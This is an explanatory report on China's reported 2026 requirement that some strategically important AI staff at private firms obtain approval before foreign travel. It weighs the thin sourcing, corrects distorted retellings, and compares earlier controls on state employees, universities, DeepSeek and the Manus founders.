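# Who falls under China's 2026 travel approval requirement for AI staff

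## What did the May 2026 report say, and how well is it supported?

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg News reported that some AI professionals at private Chinese firms now need official permission before they travel abroad. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and did not say how many. The Chinese government has published no text of such a requirement, and as of early December 2026 no official appears to have confirmed or denied it in public. Almost all public information about whom it covers therefore comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

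According to Bloomberg's sources, government agencies had begun to restrict travel by people who do advanced AI work and whom the authorities consider strategically important. These people need approval from the "relevant authorities" before a trip, and the sources said the agencies had already informed some startup founders, researchers and executives. The full text is available in *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which the Indian news site ThePrint republished automatically from Bloomberg's feed. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), time-stamped 08:12 UTC, shows non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs.

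Bloomberg named two firms as examples. Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also builds the Qwen family of AI models. DeepSeek is an AI developer that became famous in January 2025 with its openly released model R1; it belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to The Information's *Deepseek* page. "Private" here means only that the state does not own the firm. (Alibaba's shares trade on public stock exchanges.)

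Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear how broadly the curbs would affect staff across the industry, what seniority they might target and which roles the authorities might add. It didn't say how many people had been informed, name any of them or identify a deciding agency. It also cited no document and gave no starting date beyond "have begun". The report's first sentence implies that people at both Alibaba and DeepSeek face restrictions, but the passage about founders, researchers and executives doesn't connect any of them to a particular employer.

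### Four controls that are easy to confuse

Chinese authorities and employers limit foreign travel in several ways, and press coverage of the May report often slid from one to another. Four of these controls need separate names:

- Travel reporting is a duty to tell the authorities about a planned trip, without needing their permission. Some private-sector AI engineers had been under this duty for some time before May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said.
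- An approval requirement is a duty to get official permission before each trip. A startup founder under this duty who wants to speak at a conference in Singapore, say, has to wait for a yes.
- Passport custody means that an employer or authority holds a person's passport, so that travel needs its cooperation. High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek staff in March 2025, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* retold.
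- An exit ban is an official decision that a person may not leave China, and border officers enforce it. In March 2026 the authorities told two co-founders of Manus, an AI startup that Meta had bought for $2 billion, that they could not leave, as Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relayed from the Financial Times.

These measures can work together. An employer that holds its employees' passports can enforce an approval requirement by refusing to return them. But an engineer who only has to report a trip can go unless somebody intervenes, while one who needs approval has to stay until somebody agrees. For those who already reported their trips, the news in May was that they now needed the authorities' approval before leaving.

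A refused approval may be a different measure from an exit ban, even though it would feel much like one to the person who wanted to travel. An exit ban is enforced at the border, where an officer sees the person's name on a screen and turns them back. Bloomberg did not report what happens at the airport to someone who needs approval and tries to leave without it, or whether the agencies have ever refused anyone.

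### Who has confirmed it

Nobody has confirmed the Bloomberg report on the record. Bloomberg faxed a request for comment to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology industry, and got no response. Representatives of Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond either. The full text, as carried by ThePrint, does not mention Bloomberg contacting the National Immigration Administration, which runs China's border checks and carries out exit bans.

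These silences are weak evidence either way. A company would have good reason not to discuss such a requirement with a foreign news agency if its staff were subject to it, and might still prefer to stay out of a story about state security if they were not.

Reuters picked up the story the same day. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, repeated the claim in a few lines and added that Reuters "couldn't immediately verify the report". News agencies use this wording when they pass on a competitor's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not confirmed the story itself within hours of publication, not that it had found reasons to doubt it. Reuters does not appear to have published a confirmation later.

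Foreign reporters would normally raise a story like this with the Chinese government at the foreign ministry's regular press conference. On the day of its report, Bloomberg asked there about Iranian uranium, a maritime surveillance plan and Guinean bauxite, but not about AI staff, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2026* (2026). That session may well have taken place before the story came out, since Bloomberg published at 16:12 Beijing time and the ministry posted its transcript at 17:52. The subject doesn't come up in the first briefing that certainly followed the story, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 27, 2026* (2026), or in the ministry's transcripts for 28 and 29 May. The published record of that week shows no reporter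 asking about the requirement, so the spokesperson did not decline to comment on it.

### One source, many articles

Bloomberg appears to have been the only outlet with its own sources for the requirement, despite dozens of headlines about it. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, in Singapore's The Straits Times, opens in Bloomberg's own words, so it is a reprint. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) is a careful summary that uses "reportedly" where it should and notes that nobody knows whether seniority or role decides who needs approval, but Fortune had no sources of its own for the requirement.

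Bloomberg published a follow-up on 28 September. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, says that some spouses and children now needed approval as well. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), adds that two of Bloomberg's sources described agencies informing several specialists about their relatives' trips. The follow-up shows that Bloomberg stood by its May report four months later and that people were still willing to talk to its reporters. It doesn't independently confirm the May report, because the same newsroom published both stories and readers can't tell whether the same people spoke to it twice.

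Three other news organisations have reported independently on related measures. The Financial Times cited three people with knowledge of the meeting at which officials told the Manus founders to stay in China. The Information had its own account of the DeepSeek passports. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province were warning AI leaders against travel to the United States, though there was no official ban. These reports of Chinese authorities or employers trying to keep AI people at home make Bloomberg's story easier to believe, but they don't confirm it. An employer holding passports in 2025 doesn't show that government agencies were demanding travel approvals in 2026.

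The core claim, that agencies have told some private-sector AI people to get approval before going abroad, is probably true and is the best-supported part of the report. A founder who was told to seek approval would know this at first hand, as would a colleague who saw the founder cancel a trip. The claim that the authorities select people by judging their importance to the country deserves somewhat less confidence. Only someone inside the government, or someone repeating such a person, could know how the authorities picked that founder or whom they mean to add next, and Bloomberg did not describe its sources' positions. Bloomberg's statements that the measure suggests "an escalation" and that Beijing now treats elite engineers as strategic assets are its own interpretation.

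### How retellings changed the claim

Most of the distortions exaggerate the size of the group. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens with the statement that China requires "people working in AI at private firms" to secure approval before leaving the country. Read literally, that would include every junior developer at every Chinese AI startup. Several sentences later, the article mentions a list to which the authorities add individuals, which only makes sense if most people are not on it. It also calls the measure a "travel ban", though people with approval may travel.

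The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, also omits the word "among". It says Chinese AI startup founders, researchers and executives "are now subject to" the restrictions, as if all of them were. Bloomberg had written that founders, researchers and executives were among those informed, who may be only a small fraction of the people in each of those roles.

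The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* differs most from Bloomberg's story, saying that top researchers at private companies are surrendering their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's story doesn't mention passports under the new measure. It says only that state-owned enterprises hold those of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials. The detail probably came from the DeepSeek case, which The Next Web treated as the start of the same policy and wrongly dated to "earlier this year". Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* covered the DeepSeek passports on 22 March 2025, fourteen months before Bloomberg's story.

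The Next Web then described the passport requirement as an exit ban in practice, which conflates an approval requirement, passport custody and an exit ban. It also said "several thousand researchers" were affected, without citing a source. Bloomberg gave no figure, and nobody else has published one with any visible basis.

Errors of this kind spread from one article to another. Two days after Bloomberg's report, King of Computer Media's *China Expands AI Talent Exit Controls* (2026) stated in its headline that Alibaba and DeepSeek executives were "reportedly asked to surrender passports". A reader who saw both articles could easily take the second as support for the first.

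The coverage also differs on what must be strategically important. Bloomberg wrote that the authorities consider the individuals strategically important, while Ghosh applied the phrase to their work and The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* applied it to their projects. A test based on projects might require a whole team to get approval, while a test based on individuals might apply to only some of its members. The Decoder also wrote that the move "isn't new", citing the 2025 advice against visiting the United States. But that advice covered one country and left the decision to the traveller, whereas the reported rule requires approval for all foreign travel.

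The starting date also changed between reports. InternetUA said the restrictions had been in place since the beginning of 2026, while 黃 said only "earlier this year". Bloomberg's May text shows only that the agencies had begun by 26 May, and doesn't support January or any other month as the start.

### Why "rule" is a loose word

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) used the word "rules" in its headline. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* stated the restrictions as fact and likened them to "rules for academics and nuclear scientists." The word "rules" suggests more than anyone knows about the restrictions.

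A rule ordinarily describes a class of people, so anyone who reads it can work out whether it covers them. The people in Bloomberg's report learned that they needed approval because an agency told them. An Alibaba engineer who has heard nothing has no text to look up, and can't tell whether the authorities have passed them over or haven't got to them yet. Chinese law uses narrower categories, namely laws passed by the national legislature, regulations issued by the State Council (China's cabinet), and rules issued by ministries. The issuing body ordinarily has to publish them. Nobody has shown that the approval requirement is any of these.

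A document may still exist. An agency could be working from an internal notice with criteria attached, or only from instructions given over the phone. Without the text, outsiders can't check who issued the requirement, how long a person stays under it, or whether there is a penalty for ignoring it.

By contrast, the State Council published the text of Order No. 841, its regulation on exit and entry administration, in July 2026. On 15 September, the day the order took effect, AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that it provides for exit bans on people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security. A lawyer can read those conditions and argue that a client doesn't meet them. As far as anyone outside the government knows, a founder who has had a call from an agency about approval for foreign trips has no written conditions to dispute.

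## Who is on the lists, and how are they chosen?

Nobody has published the conditions for needing approval. The only public account of how people are chosen is one sentence from Bloomberg, whose sources said officials assess each person's "critical importance to the country" and add individuals to a list on that basis, "rather than just their seniority or place of employment". The sentence has the same wording in two full copies of Bloomberg's text, ThePrint's and The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*.

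Bloomberg referred to "the list", which TrendForce changed to "restriction lists". Outsiders don't know whether the authorities keep one central record or several agencies each keep their own, so "the lists" can only mean whatever records exist of people who need approval.

Bloomberg described the people affected as both strategically important and "involved in advanced AI work", so importance alone is not enough. A leading battery chemist would meet only the first condition, and a programmer who maintains an old chatbot for a shopping site would probably meet neither. "Involved in" is loose enough that it could include a chief executive who has never trained a model but decides which models the company trains.

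### What the word "just" changes

The word "just" in Bloomberg's sentence means that officials may still consider an engineer's rank and employer, but that these alone don't decide whether she needs approval. Without "just", the sentence would mean that officials ignore both, so being a vice-president at Alibaba would make no difference.

Many retellings dropped the qualification that the authorities don't choose people by job title or employer alone. TrendForce wrote that the authorities choose people for their strategic importance "rather than job title or employer", and Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* has "rather than their seniority or employer". Tom's Hardware kept the qualification with "not just", as did the Indian magazine Business Today with "rather than job titles alone", though it left out employers.

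Other passages in Bloomberg's reporting also suggest that rank and employer still matter. In May it wrote that nobody knew what level of seniority the authorities might target, which suggests that seniority played some part. Its September follow-up, reprinted by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), says the people whom agencies had told about wider restrictions included "heads of strategically important companies", a group defined by employer and job. This evidence is indirect, since the September passage describes who had heard of the new restrictions, not how officials first chose those people.

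We can only guess how rank and employer might affect the assessment. Officials could start with the leading AI companies, collect names from each, and then judge each person individually, in which case they might never consider a gifted engineer at an obscure firm. Or they could start with people they already know from papers and conferences, and treat a senior title as one more sign of importance. Bloomberg's sentence is consistent with both methods, which would produce rather different lists.

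### Founders, researchers and executives

Bloomberg's sources said that by late May agencies had informed "a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives". The September follow-up similarly describes China's most influential tech talent as entrepreneurs, researchers and executives.

Bloomberg calls the people in the May group "key industry professionals". The authorities can evidently put researchers on the lists, but the mention of researchers doesn't show that they have listed ordinary or junior ones. A researcher who runs the training of a company's main model is clearly a key professional, while a graduate who joined the same team last month and checks its test results probably isn't. Bloomberg did not say how important a researcher must be to be listed.

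Some retellings filled the gap with a guess about rank. Business Today wrote of "senior researchers" and "key executives", and Gulf News of "senior AI workers". The guess may be right for most of the people concerned, but someone can be key to a company without being senior. For example, a test of rank would miss a 27-year-old who manages nobody but invented a cheaper way to train models, whereas a test of importance might include them.

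Bloomberg also wrote that founders, researchers and executives were "among" those informed, so there may be others. It did not list engineers, although the same article says elite AI engineers are now seen as strategic assets. The omission matters little because AI companies use "researcher" and "engineer" loosely, often for people who do much the same work.

Founders and executives are almost always senior, so a system based only on rank would have included many of them too. Only the inclusion of researchers hints at other criteria, and Bloomberg didn't give their rank. No published case shows a mid-level employee who needs approval, or a top manager at a leading AI company who doesn't. The evidence that officials look beyond rank is therefore what anonymous sources said about the officials' reasoning, which is less certain than Bloomberg's claim that some people now need approval.

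### Choosing people instead of posts

China's state-owned enterprises are known to hold the passports of their senior executives. This restriction is based on post, so anyone who has the company's organisation chart and knows which posts are covered can identify who is restricted. If selection is purely by post, the restriction ends for an executive who leaves and begins for the successor.

No documented case shows how people are individually selected in practice, so what follows is inference from the reported criterion.

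Suppose a company's model team has a mid-level engineer who worked out how to train a large model on fewer chips, and a director who manages the team's budget and hiring. A system based on posts would restrict the director, while one based on individuals could restrict the engineer and leave out the director, whom the company could replace within a few months. If the engineer then moved to a startup, she would still know how to train the model and would be about as important to the country as before, so she would presumably still need approval to travel abroad. Her successor would not need approval simply for holding her old post.

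Under such a system, the engineer's colleagues can't tell from her title whether she needs approval, and the startup that hires her may not know unless she or an agency tells it. Her old employer also couldn't have exempted her by giving her a more junior title.

Choosing people by importance would also take more work than choosing them by title. Anyone can read a title on an organization chart, but judging an engineer's importance requires somebody who understands her work or trusts the word of somebody who does. Who makes this assessment is unknown. Importance also changes faster than a post. If a rival lab publishes the engineer's training method six months later, the main reason for restricting her may be gone, and the authorities would have to review her case to notice.

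The system may well be a mixture, given the word "just". The requirement might apply more or less automatically to the heads of the best-known AI companies, while the people below them are assessed individually. Bloomberg's reporting doesn't rule this out.

### Which categories of people need approval?

For several kinds of people the coverage has to be worked out from the criterion, or can't be worked out at all.

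It is unclear whether the lists include university staff. Bloomberg wrote that Beijing has restricted travel by prominent college researchers for years, but that control predates the 2026 requirement, and the people Bloomberg described as newly informed work in industry. A professor who has also founded an AI company might be listed as a founder, but it is unclear whether the authorities would do this, since they may already control the professor's travel through the university.

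The reported duty is to get approval before embarking on overseas travel, which makes it harder to apply to employees already posted abroad. An Alibaba engineer who lives in Singapore, for example, has no upcoming trip to be approved. If she were on the lists and came home to Hangzhou for a family wedding, she would presumably need approval to return to Singapore. Her original posting might fall under another measure. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes outbound investment rules, in effect since 1 July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff to other countries in relation to prohibited exports. Those rules apply based on what the company is exporting, regardless of how important the engineer is.

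It is unclear whether the approval requirement applies to foreign nationals working at Chinese firms. Bloomberg's May text doesn't mention nationality. InternetUA's summary of the September follow-up says the restrictions apply to Chinese citizens, though InternetUA may have added that detail itself. AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) also refers to citizens, but it is about the border rules that took effect on 15 September, which Bloomberg treats as a separate measure.

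In the table below, "reported" means Bloomberg's sources said agencies had informed some people in the category, never all of them. "Inferable" means the criterion gives a reason to expect coverage, but nobody has reported a case. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't point clearly either way.

| Category | Coverage | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Startup founders | Reported | Agencies had informed some by May. The Business Times has "prominent" founders in September. |
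| Executives | Reported | Agencies had informed some by May. How senior an executive must be is unknown. |
| Researchers | Reported | Agencies had informed some by May, all of them "key industry professionals". Nothing shows that ordinary researchers need approval. |
| Junior engineers | Unknown | Low rank alone may not exclude them, but nobody has reported a case. |
| University staff | Unknown | Older controls apply to prominent researchers. Whether the new lists include any is unclear. |
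| Employees posted abroad | Unknown | The reported duty concerns trips out of China. It might apply when a listed person visits home and wants to leave again. |
| Former employees | Inferable | A person's importance need not end with the job. Nobody has reported what happens when a listed person resigns. |
| Foreign nationals | Unknown | Bloomberg's May text doesn't mention nationality. |

"Former employees" is the only category marked inferable, and the inference is weaker for some former employees than for others. A researcher who leaves DeepSeek to start a rival company is probably no less important to the country than before, but if she leaves to open a restaurant, her knowledge will gradually become outdated.

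### What nobody has disclosed about selection

No credible figure for the number of people on the lists has come to light. The Next Web's article mentions "several thousand researchers" without giving a source, in arguing that the controls will be harder to enforce as they spread from "a handful of DeepSeek staff" to researchers across the Chinese AI industry. The figure looks like a guess at how many such researchers there are.

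Some reports also use vaguer words for quantity. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* says "numerous individuals" would need approval, but Bloomberg didn't indicate how many. InternetUA's "several" refers only to specialists whom agencies had told about their relatives' trips, so the total could be far larger.

The firms are almost as obscure. Information Age turned Bloomberg's two examples, Alibaba and DeepSeek, into the whole group by writing that the restrictions apply to talent "at two of the top tech companies". That is probably too narrow. Bloomberg's sources spoke of startup founders in the plural, while DeepSeek has one well-known founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba stopped being a startup long ago. At least one more company is therefore likely to have somebody on the lists. (Bloomberg did not say whether Liang is on them.)

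The Next Web offers no evidence that anyone at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, needs approval to travel, though it noted that the company had not commented on the travel curbs. It reported that Chinese agencies had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they got clearance first, and that Moonshot was among several startups considering moving their incorporation back to mainland China. The funding instruction makes a firm a plausible candidate for travel controls too, but does not show that its staff need approval.

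No report has named a person on the lists either. TrendForce's article names the two Manus co-founders under an exit ban, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, but the authorities imposed that ban while investigating Meta's purchase of the company. The ban isn't evidence that anyone had assessed their importance and put them on the lists. Bloomberg's sources also said the plan to restrict AI staff wasn't necessarily linked to Manus.

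The Chinese-language coverage found so far doesn't fill these gaps. 黃 retold Bloomberg's September story with the same two companies as examples. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) did the same, adding only that sources expected the list to grow gradually. Other reports in the Chinese press may give a figure, a third company or a name.

The indicators officials use to judge "critical importance to the country" are perhaps the largest unknown, because the phrase can mean at least two things. An engineer may matter because she could leak secrets, or because she could leave for good and use her skills to build something for a foreign company. Bloomberg's sources said that guarding against technology leaks remains a key policy goal, and if that is the main concern, officials should care about access to unreleased models, training methods and chip designs. A system administrator with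 access to a lab's unreleased models could leak a great deal yet be easy to replace, while the government may badly want to keep a brilliant researcher who has just finished a doctorate and knows no secrets. Which of them the authorities would list depends on which worry comes first.

Some news outlets substitute their own phrases for the missing indicators. Tom's Hardware wrote that the assessments looked at people's impact on China's AI ambitions, and Business Today wrote that they looked at people's relevance to "national technology priorities". Both paraphrases are reasonable, but a researcher couldn't tell from either whether papers, patents, a large shareholding or access to a particular model would put her on the lists.

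Nobody has said whether a listing expires. The September follow-up reports a plan to add people over time but doesn't mention removing anyone. A listing might lapse after a fixed period, end when officials decide the person no longer matters, or stay in place until someone removes it. A founder who has sold her company and stopped working on AI could not find out from any published source which of these applies to her.

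## Who needed permission to travel before May 2026?

When Bloomberg published its report in May 2026, millions of Chinese state employees already needed permission to go abroad. For most of them, the requirement was tied to the post, so anyone who headed a state-owned bank, for example, needed approval. AI staff at private companies came under pressure over their travel much later. The earliest case reported in the press dates from 2024, and until 2026 officials and employers mostly relied on advice, reporting requirements and, at one company, holding employees' passports.

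### Officials and other state employees

Beijing issued its first rule on officials' private travel in 1999, to stop senior officials from defecting or fleeing with embezzled money. The rule was vague and told local governments to tighten control over private trips by officials above the rank of director, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (2024). From 2014, during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, the authorities extended the controls to key state-owned financial institutions and to the leaders of state companies and universities. By 2024 the controls covered almost all civil servants, most employees of state-owned enterprises and the state-owned finance sector, and the leaders of universities and hospitals. The newspaper drew on dozens of published regulations as well as anonymous sources, so this account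 is much better supported than anything known about AI staff.

Nobody has published a total. The newspaper could say only that the people affected are among the 167 million who work for non-private employers in Chinese cities. That figure is an upper limit, and the actual total is probably much lower.

Bloomberg mentioned only senior executives and Party officials when it described whose passports state-owned enterprises hold, but Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the authorities had extended passport "safekeeping" to lower-level employees, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reported in 2025 that one school had warned an employee she could lose her job for going abroad without permission. A message in the staff group chat read: "We will currently not permit any overseas vacations." The newspaper added that some kindergarten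 teachers, doctors and government contractors had been ordered to hand in their passports.

Some employers outside the core state sector have also checked or restricted their workers' foreign travel. The South China Morning Post reported that a mixed-ownership media group in southern China started confiscating all its journalists' passports in spring 2024. A residential district in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, was already checking the foreign travel plans of community-level contractors in 2022, although they weren't civil servants.

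Human Rights Watch wrote that the authorities give corruption and leaks of state secrets as their reasons. Radio Free Asia's *Is China taking away people's passports?* adds the fear that travellers won't come back. Corruption has little to do with AI researchers, but the other two concerns apply to them at least as much as to hospital directors.

In practice, state employees have to apply to "borrow" their own passports. Employers make the final decision, and some are much stricter than others. An official in a southeastern province told the South China Morning Post that her request to attend her son's graduation at Oxford was refused on the grounds that there was no precedent for approving such a trip. Police and border officers receive updated lists of restricted people, so they could stop someone who had secretly kept a passport.

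### How one university does it

Zhejiang Normal University is a public university in the same province as Alibaba and DeepSeek's parent company. On 27 April 2026, a month before Bloomberg's story, it issued new rules on private travel by staff, *浙江师范大学教职工因私出国（境）管理规定* (2026). The rules set out how registration, passport custody and approval work together.

The university registers five groups of employees with the local police office that handles exit and entry:

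- middle managers, and people whom the university manages on the same terms
- people in government talent programmes, scientists with certain state honours or allowances, and everyone with a title equivalent to associate professor or above
- administrators on two specified grades
- people in posts with access to secrets, and those who have left such posts but are still in a cooling-off period
- anyone else whom the university thinks it necessary to register

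Suppose an associate professor of computer science wants to spend a week in Japan. Her title alone puts her in the second group. She had to hand over any passport she had within ten days of being registered. If she had none, she would need a letter from the personnel office before the police would issue one. She applies online, normally for a trip during the vacation. Her department checks the application, then the university's discipline inspectors and personnel office review it. The personnel office makes the decision, and she gets her passport only after it approves the trip.

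The approval covers one trip. To change her dates, her destination or where she changes planes, she has to apply again and wait for an answer. When she returns, she has ten days to hand the passport back, or a little longer during vacations. She must also upload a screenshot of her border-crossing record from the National Immigration Administration's mobile service, which lets the university compare her actual dates with the approved ones.

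The university refuses permission to travel on grounds such as a pending criminal case, a disciplinary investigation or a court order. It also refuses staff who are resigning or transferring to another employer, and anyone whom the relevant departments consider unsuitable to travel. This last ground is so broad that the associate professor could meet every other condition and still be unable to predict the answer.

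Staff outside the five groups keep their own passports but still need their department's approval before a private trip. The university holds passports only for the people it watches more closely. Punishments for travelling without approval range from a warning talk to formal disciplinary action.

An employee who leaves the university should have her registration cancelled and her passport returned within a month, unless she had access to secrets. The control is mostly on posts, since it ends with the job. But it also covers some people as individuals, so the distinction is less clear than Bloomberg's contrast between rank and importance might suggest. Government talent programmes select particular scientists, and the university can add people by name under the last group on the list.

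Other universities have narrower rules. Those that Changzhou University, in neighbouring Jiangsu province, issued in June 2025 cover only its division-level officials (*常州大学处级领导干部因私出国（境）管理办法*, 2025), though other rules may apply to ordinary professors. The Communist Party's organisation department at the university holds these officials' passports, and newly promoted officials have 15 working days to hand theirs in.

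### Scientists who know secrets

Access to secrets restricts travel more than rank does. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a research institute under the natural resources ministry, divides staff with access to secrets into core, important and ordinary levels (*中国测绘科学研究院因私出国（境）管理暂行办法*, 2019). It generally refuses core-level staff private trips abroad.

Its other registered employees can normally make one private trip a year, and unregistered employees can make two. The academy may allow up to three in special circumstances, such as a spouse or child's official posting abroad. Before a person with access to secrets leaves, the secrecy office has to agree to the trip and brief them. Afterwards the traveller ticks yes or no on a form to report whether anyone abroad tried to turn them against China or anything else unusual happened.

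Retired staff who knew secrets stay under the travel approval system until their cooling-off period ends, because they still know those secrets. The academy consults its secrecy office before removing them from the police register. The May 2026 report attributes similar reasoning to officials dealing with AI staff, but the academy starts from a formal secrecy classification, which an AI engineer may never have had.

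Bloomberg listed nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers among those whose travel Beijing had restricted for years, but did not say how. Mapping is a less sensitive field than nuclear science, so nuclear scientists with secret knowledge presumably face rules at least as strict as the mapping academy's. Individual nuclear institutes may well have their own rules.

### The 2025 advice to avoid the United States

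None of these systems covered engineers at private AI companies merely because of their jobs. The first sign of a wider official effort to discourage them from travelling abroad came on 28 February 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Reuters relayed the story the same weekend in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025).

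Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* describes the Journal's findings in detail, but attributes the guidance in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang to "Chinese authorities" without naming a ministry or bureau. Officials recommended that executives of major companies in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary.

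People who went anyway had to tell the authorities their travel plans before leaving and report what they had done and whom they had met when they returned. The debriefing resembles the mapping academy's form, though it applied to businesspeople with no government post.

Officials feared that AI experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as China believes happened to Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, they worried too that American companies might acquire valuable technology. GZERO Media noted that the advice followed a February meeting where Xi Jinping urged AI leaders to keep a "sense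 of national duty".

It is hard to tell how voluntary the advice was. In 2024, the founder of a major Chinese AI startup dropped a planned trip to the United States on instructions from the authorities. For that founder the advice amounted to a refusal, even though no general requirement to ask permission was known at the time. Asia Business Daily presents the decision of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to decline an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris as one of the effects of the guidance, but this is weaker evidence because he could have had other reasons.

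### The earlier reporting duty

Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their foreign trips, according to Bloomberg's sources. Getting approval first "hasn't necessarily been a requirement", according to the Bloomberg story as republished by The Edge Singapore.

Most of these engineers could presumably travel after reporting a trip, but the word "necessarily" leaves open the possibility that a few already needed permission. Bloomberg didn't say how many engineers had to report trips, when the reporting began or which office took the reports.

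This may be the same duty the Journal described a year earlier, or a separate one. The Journal described a duty for businesspeople visiting Western countries, which included a report after the trip. Bloomberg wrote about engineers and overseas travel in general, and mentioned only reporting plans. An engineer going on holiday to Thailand would have had to report the trip under Bloomberg's description, but perhaps not under the Journal's. Local governments could also have set their own rules, in which case both descriptions would be right for different people.

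### Who held the passports at DeepSeek?

The DeepSeek case is the first known instance of passport custody at a private Chinese AI company. Later articles wrongly date it to December 2025 or early 2026. Osawa and Liu (2025) first reported it in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, published by The Information on 14 March 2025. They wrote that the restrictions had begun "in recent weeks", which means the limits on staff travel started in about February or early March 2025.

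The later dates look like mistakes. The Next Web dated the first passport surrenders to 2026 but also placed them shortly after the release of R1, which fits only March 2025. There are no known reports of a second round of passport collection at the company.

Three people familiar with DeepSeek told The Information that company executives had forbidden some employees who develop its AI models to travel abroad freely. Firstpost, an Indian news site, cited the same report as saying that High-Flyer held some employees' passports to enforce this. The affected employees included research and development staff. NDTV said the aim was to stop key employees from leaving the country "without approval", which suggests that they could still ask for their passports back, as state employees do.

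The number of employees who had to surrender their passports is unknown. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder. The original report said the travel restriction applied to "some" of DeepSeek's model developers, so it probably affected well under 130 people. The Decoder wrote that employees working on AI models "must surrender their passports", which makes it sound as if all of them had to.

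The reason most often given is secrecy. NDTV wrote that the government had tightened control of DeepSeek to stop leaks of sensitive information and keep key employees from leaving. The Next Web gave a more legal-sounding reason, that researchers might have access to information that could count as a state or commercial secret, but it applied this to private AI companies in general and did not say who gave it.

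It is less clear who wanted the restriction. Osawa and Liu attributed the order to company executives. They also reported, citing two other sources, that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. The government's direct interest in the company makes it plausible that an official suggested that High-Flyer collect the passports, but the reported screening concerned only investors. The Decoder concluded that nobody had confirmed whether the travel restrictions came from DeepSeek's management or from the authorities, and nothing published since has settled it.

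Companies also have their own reasons to keep their engineers at home. DeepSeek had just become world-famous, and foreign rivals would have been glad to hire the people who built R1. High-Flyer might have held the passports without any prompting, although few private employers elsewhere would try to retain staff that way.

### The Manus founders

Manus had been trying to leave China altogether. The startup began in Beijing and became known for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its founders promised that the agent was "truly autonomous". In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved its office to Singapore, a popular destination for Chinese companies that want some distance from China. In December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that the startup would shut down its operations in China.

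Chinese authorities quickly announced a review of the deal, on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026). They evidently did not think the company's move to Singapore had put its technology beyond their reach.

In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore by then. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times account that Bloomberg Government relayed on 25 March. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* added that the two could still travel within the country and that Manus was looking for legal help. Meta maintained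 that the transaction had complied fully with the law.

Chinese officials ended the review in April by blocking Meta's acquisition and demanding that the company unwind it. Bloomberg reported that Beijing also responded by moving to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

Officials imposed an exit ban on Xiao and Ji while investigating a particular transaction, and no account of the case mentions any way for the two to apply for permission to travel. Fortune noted that China routinely bars people in all sorts of industries from leaving while it may be investigating them. The owner of a shoe factory who had sold it in breach of the investment rules could have faced the same ban, even if no one thought him important to the country's future.

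The approval requirement, by contrast, can apply to a researcher who isn't under investigation. Her travel is reportedly controlled because of her work, which doesn't end the way an investigation does.

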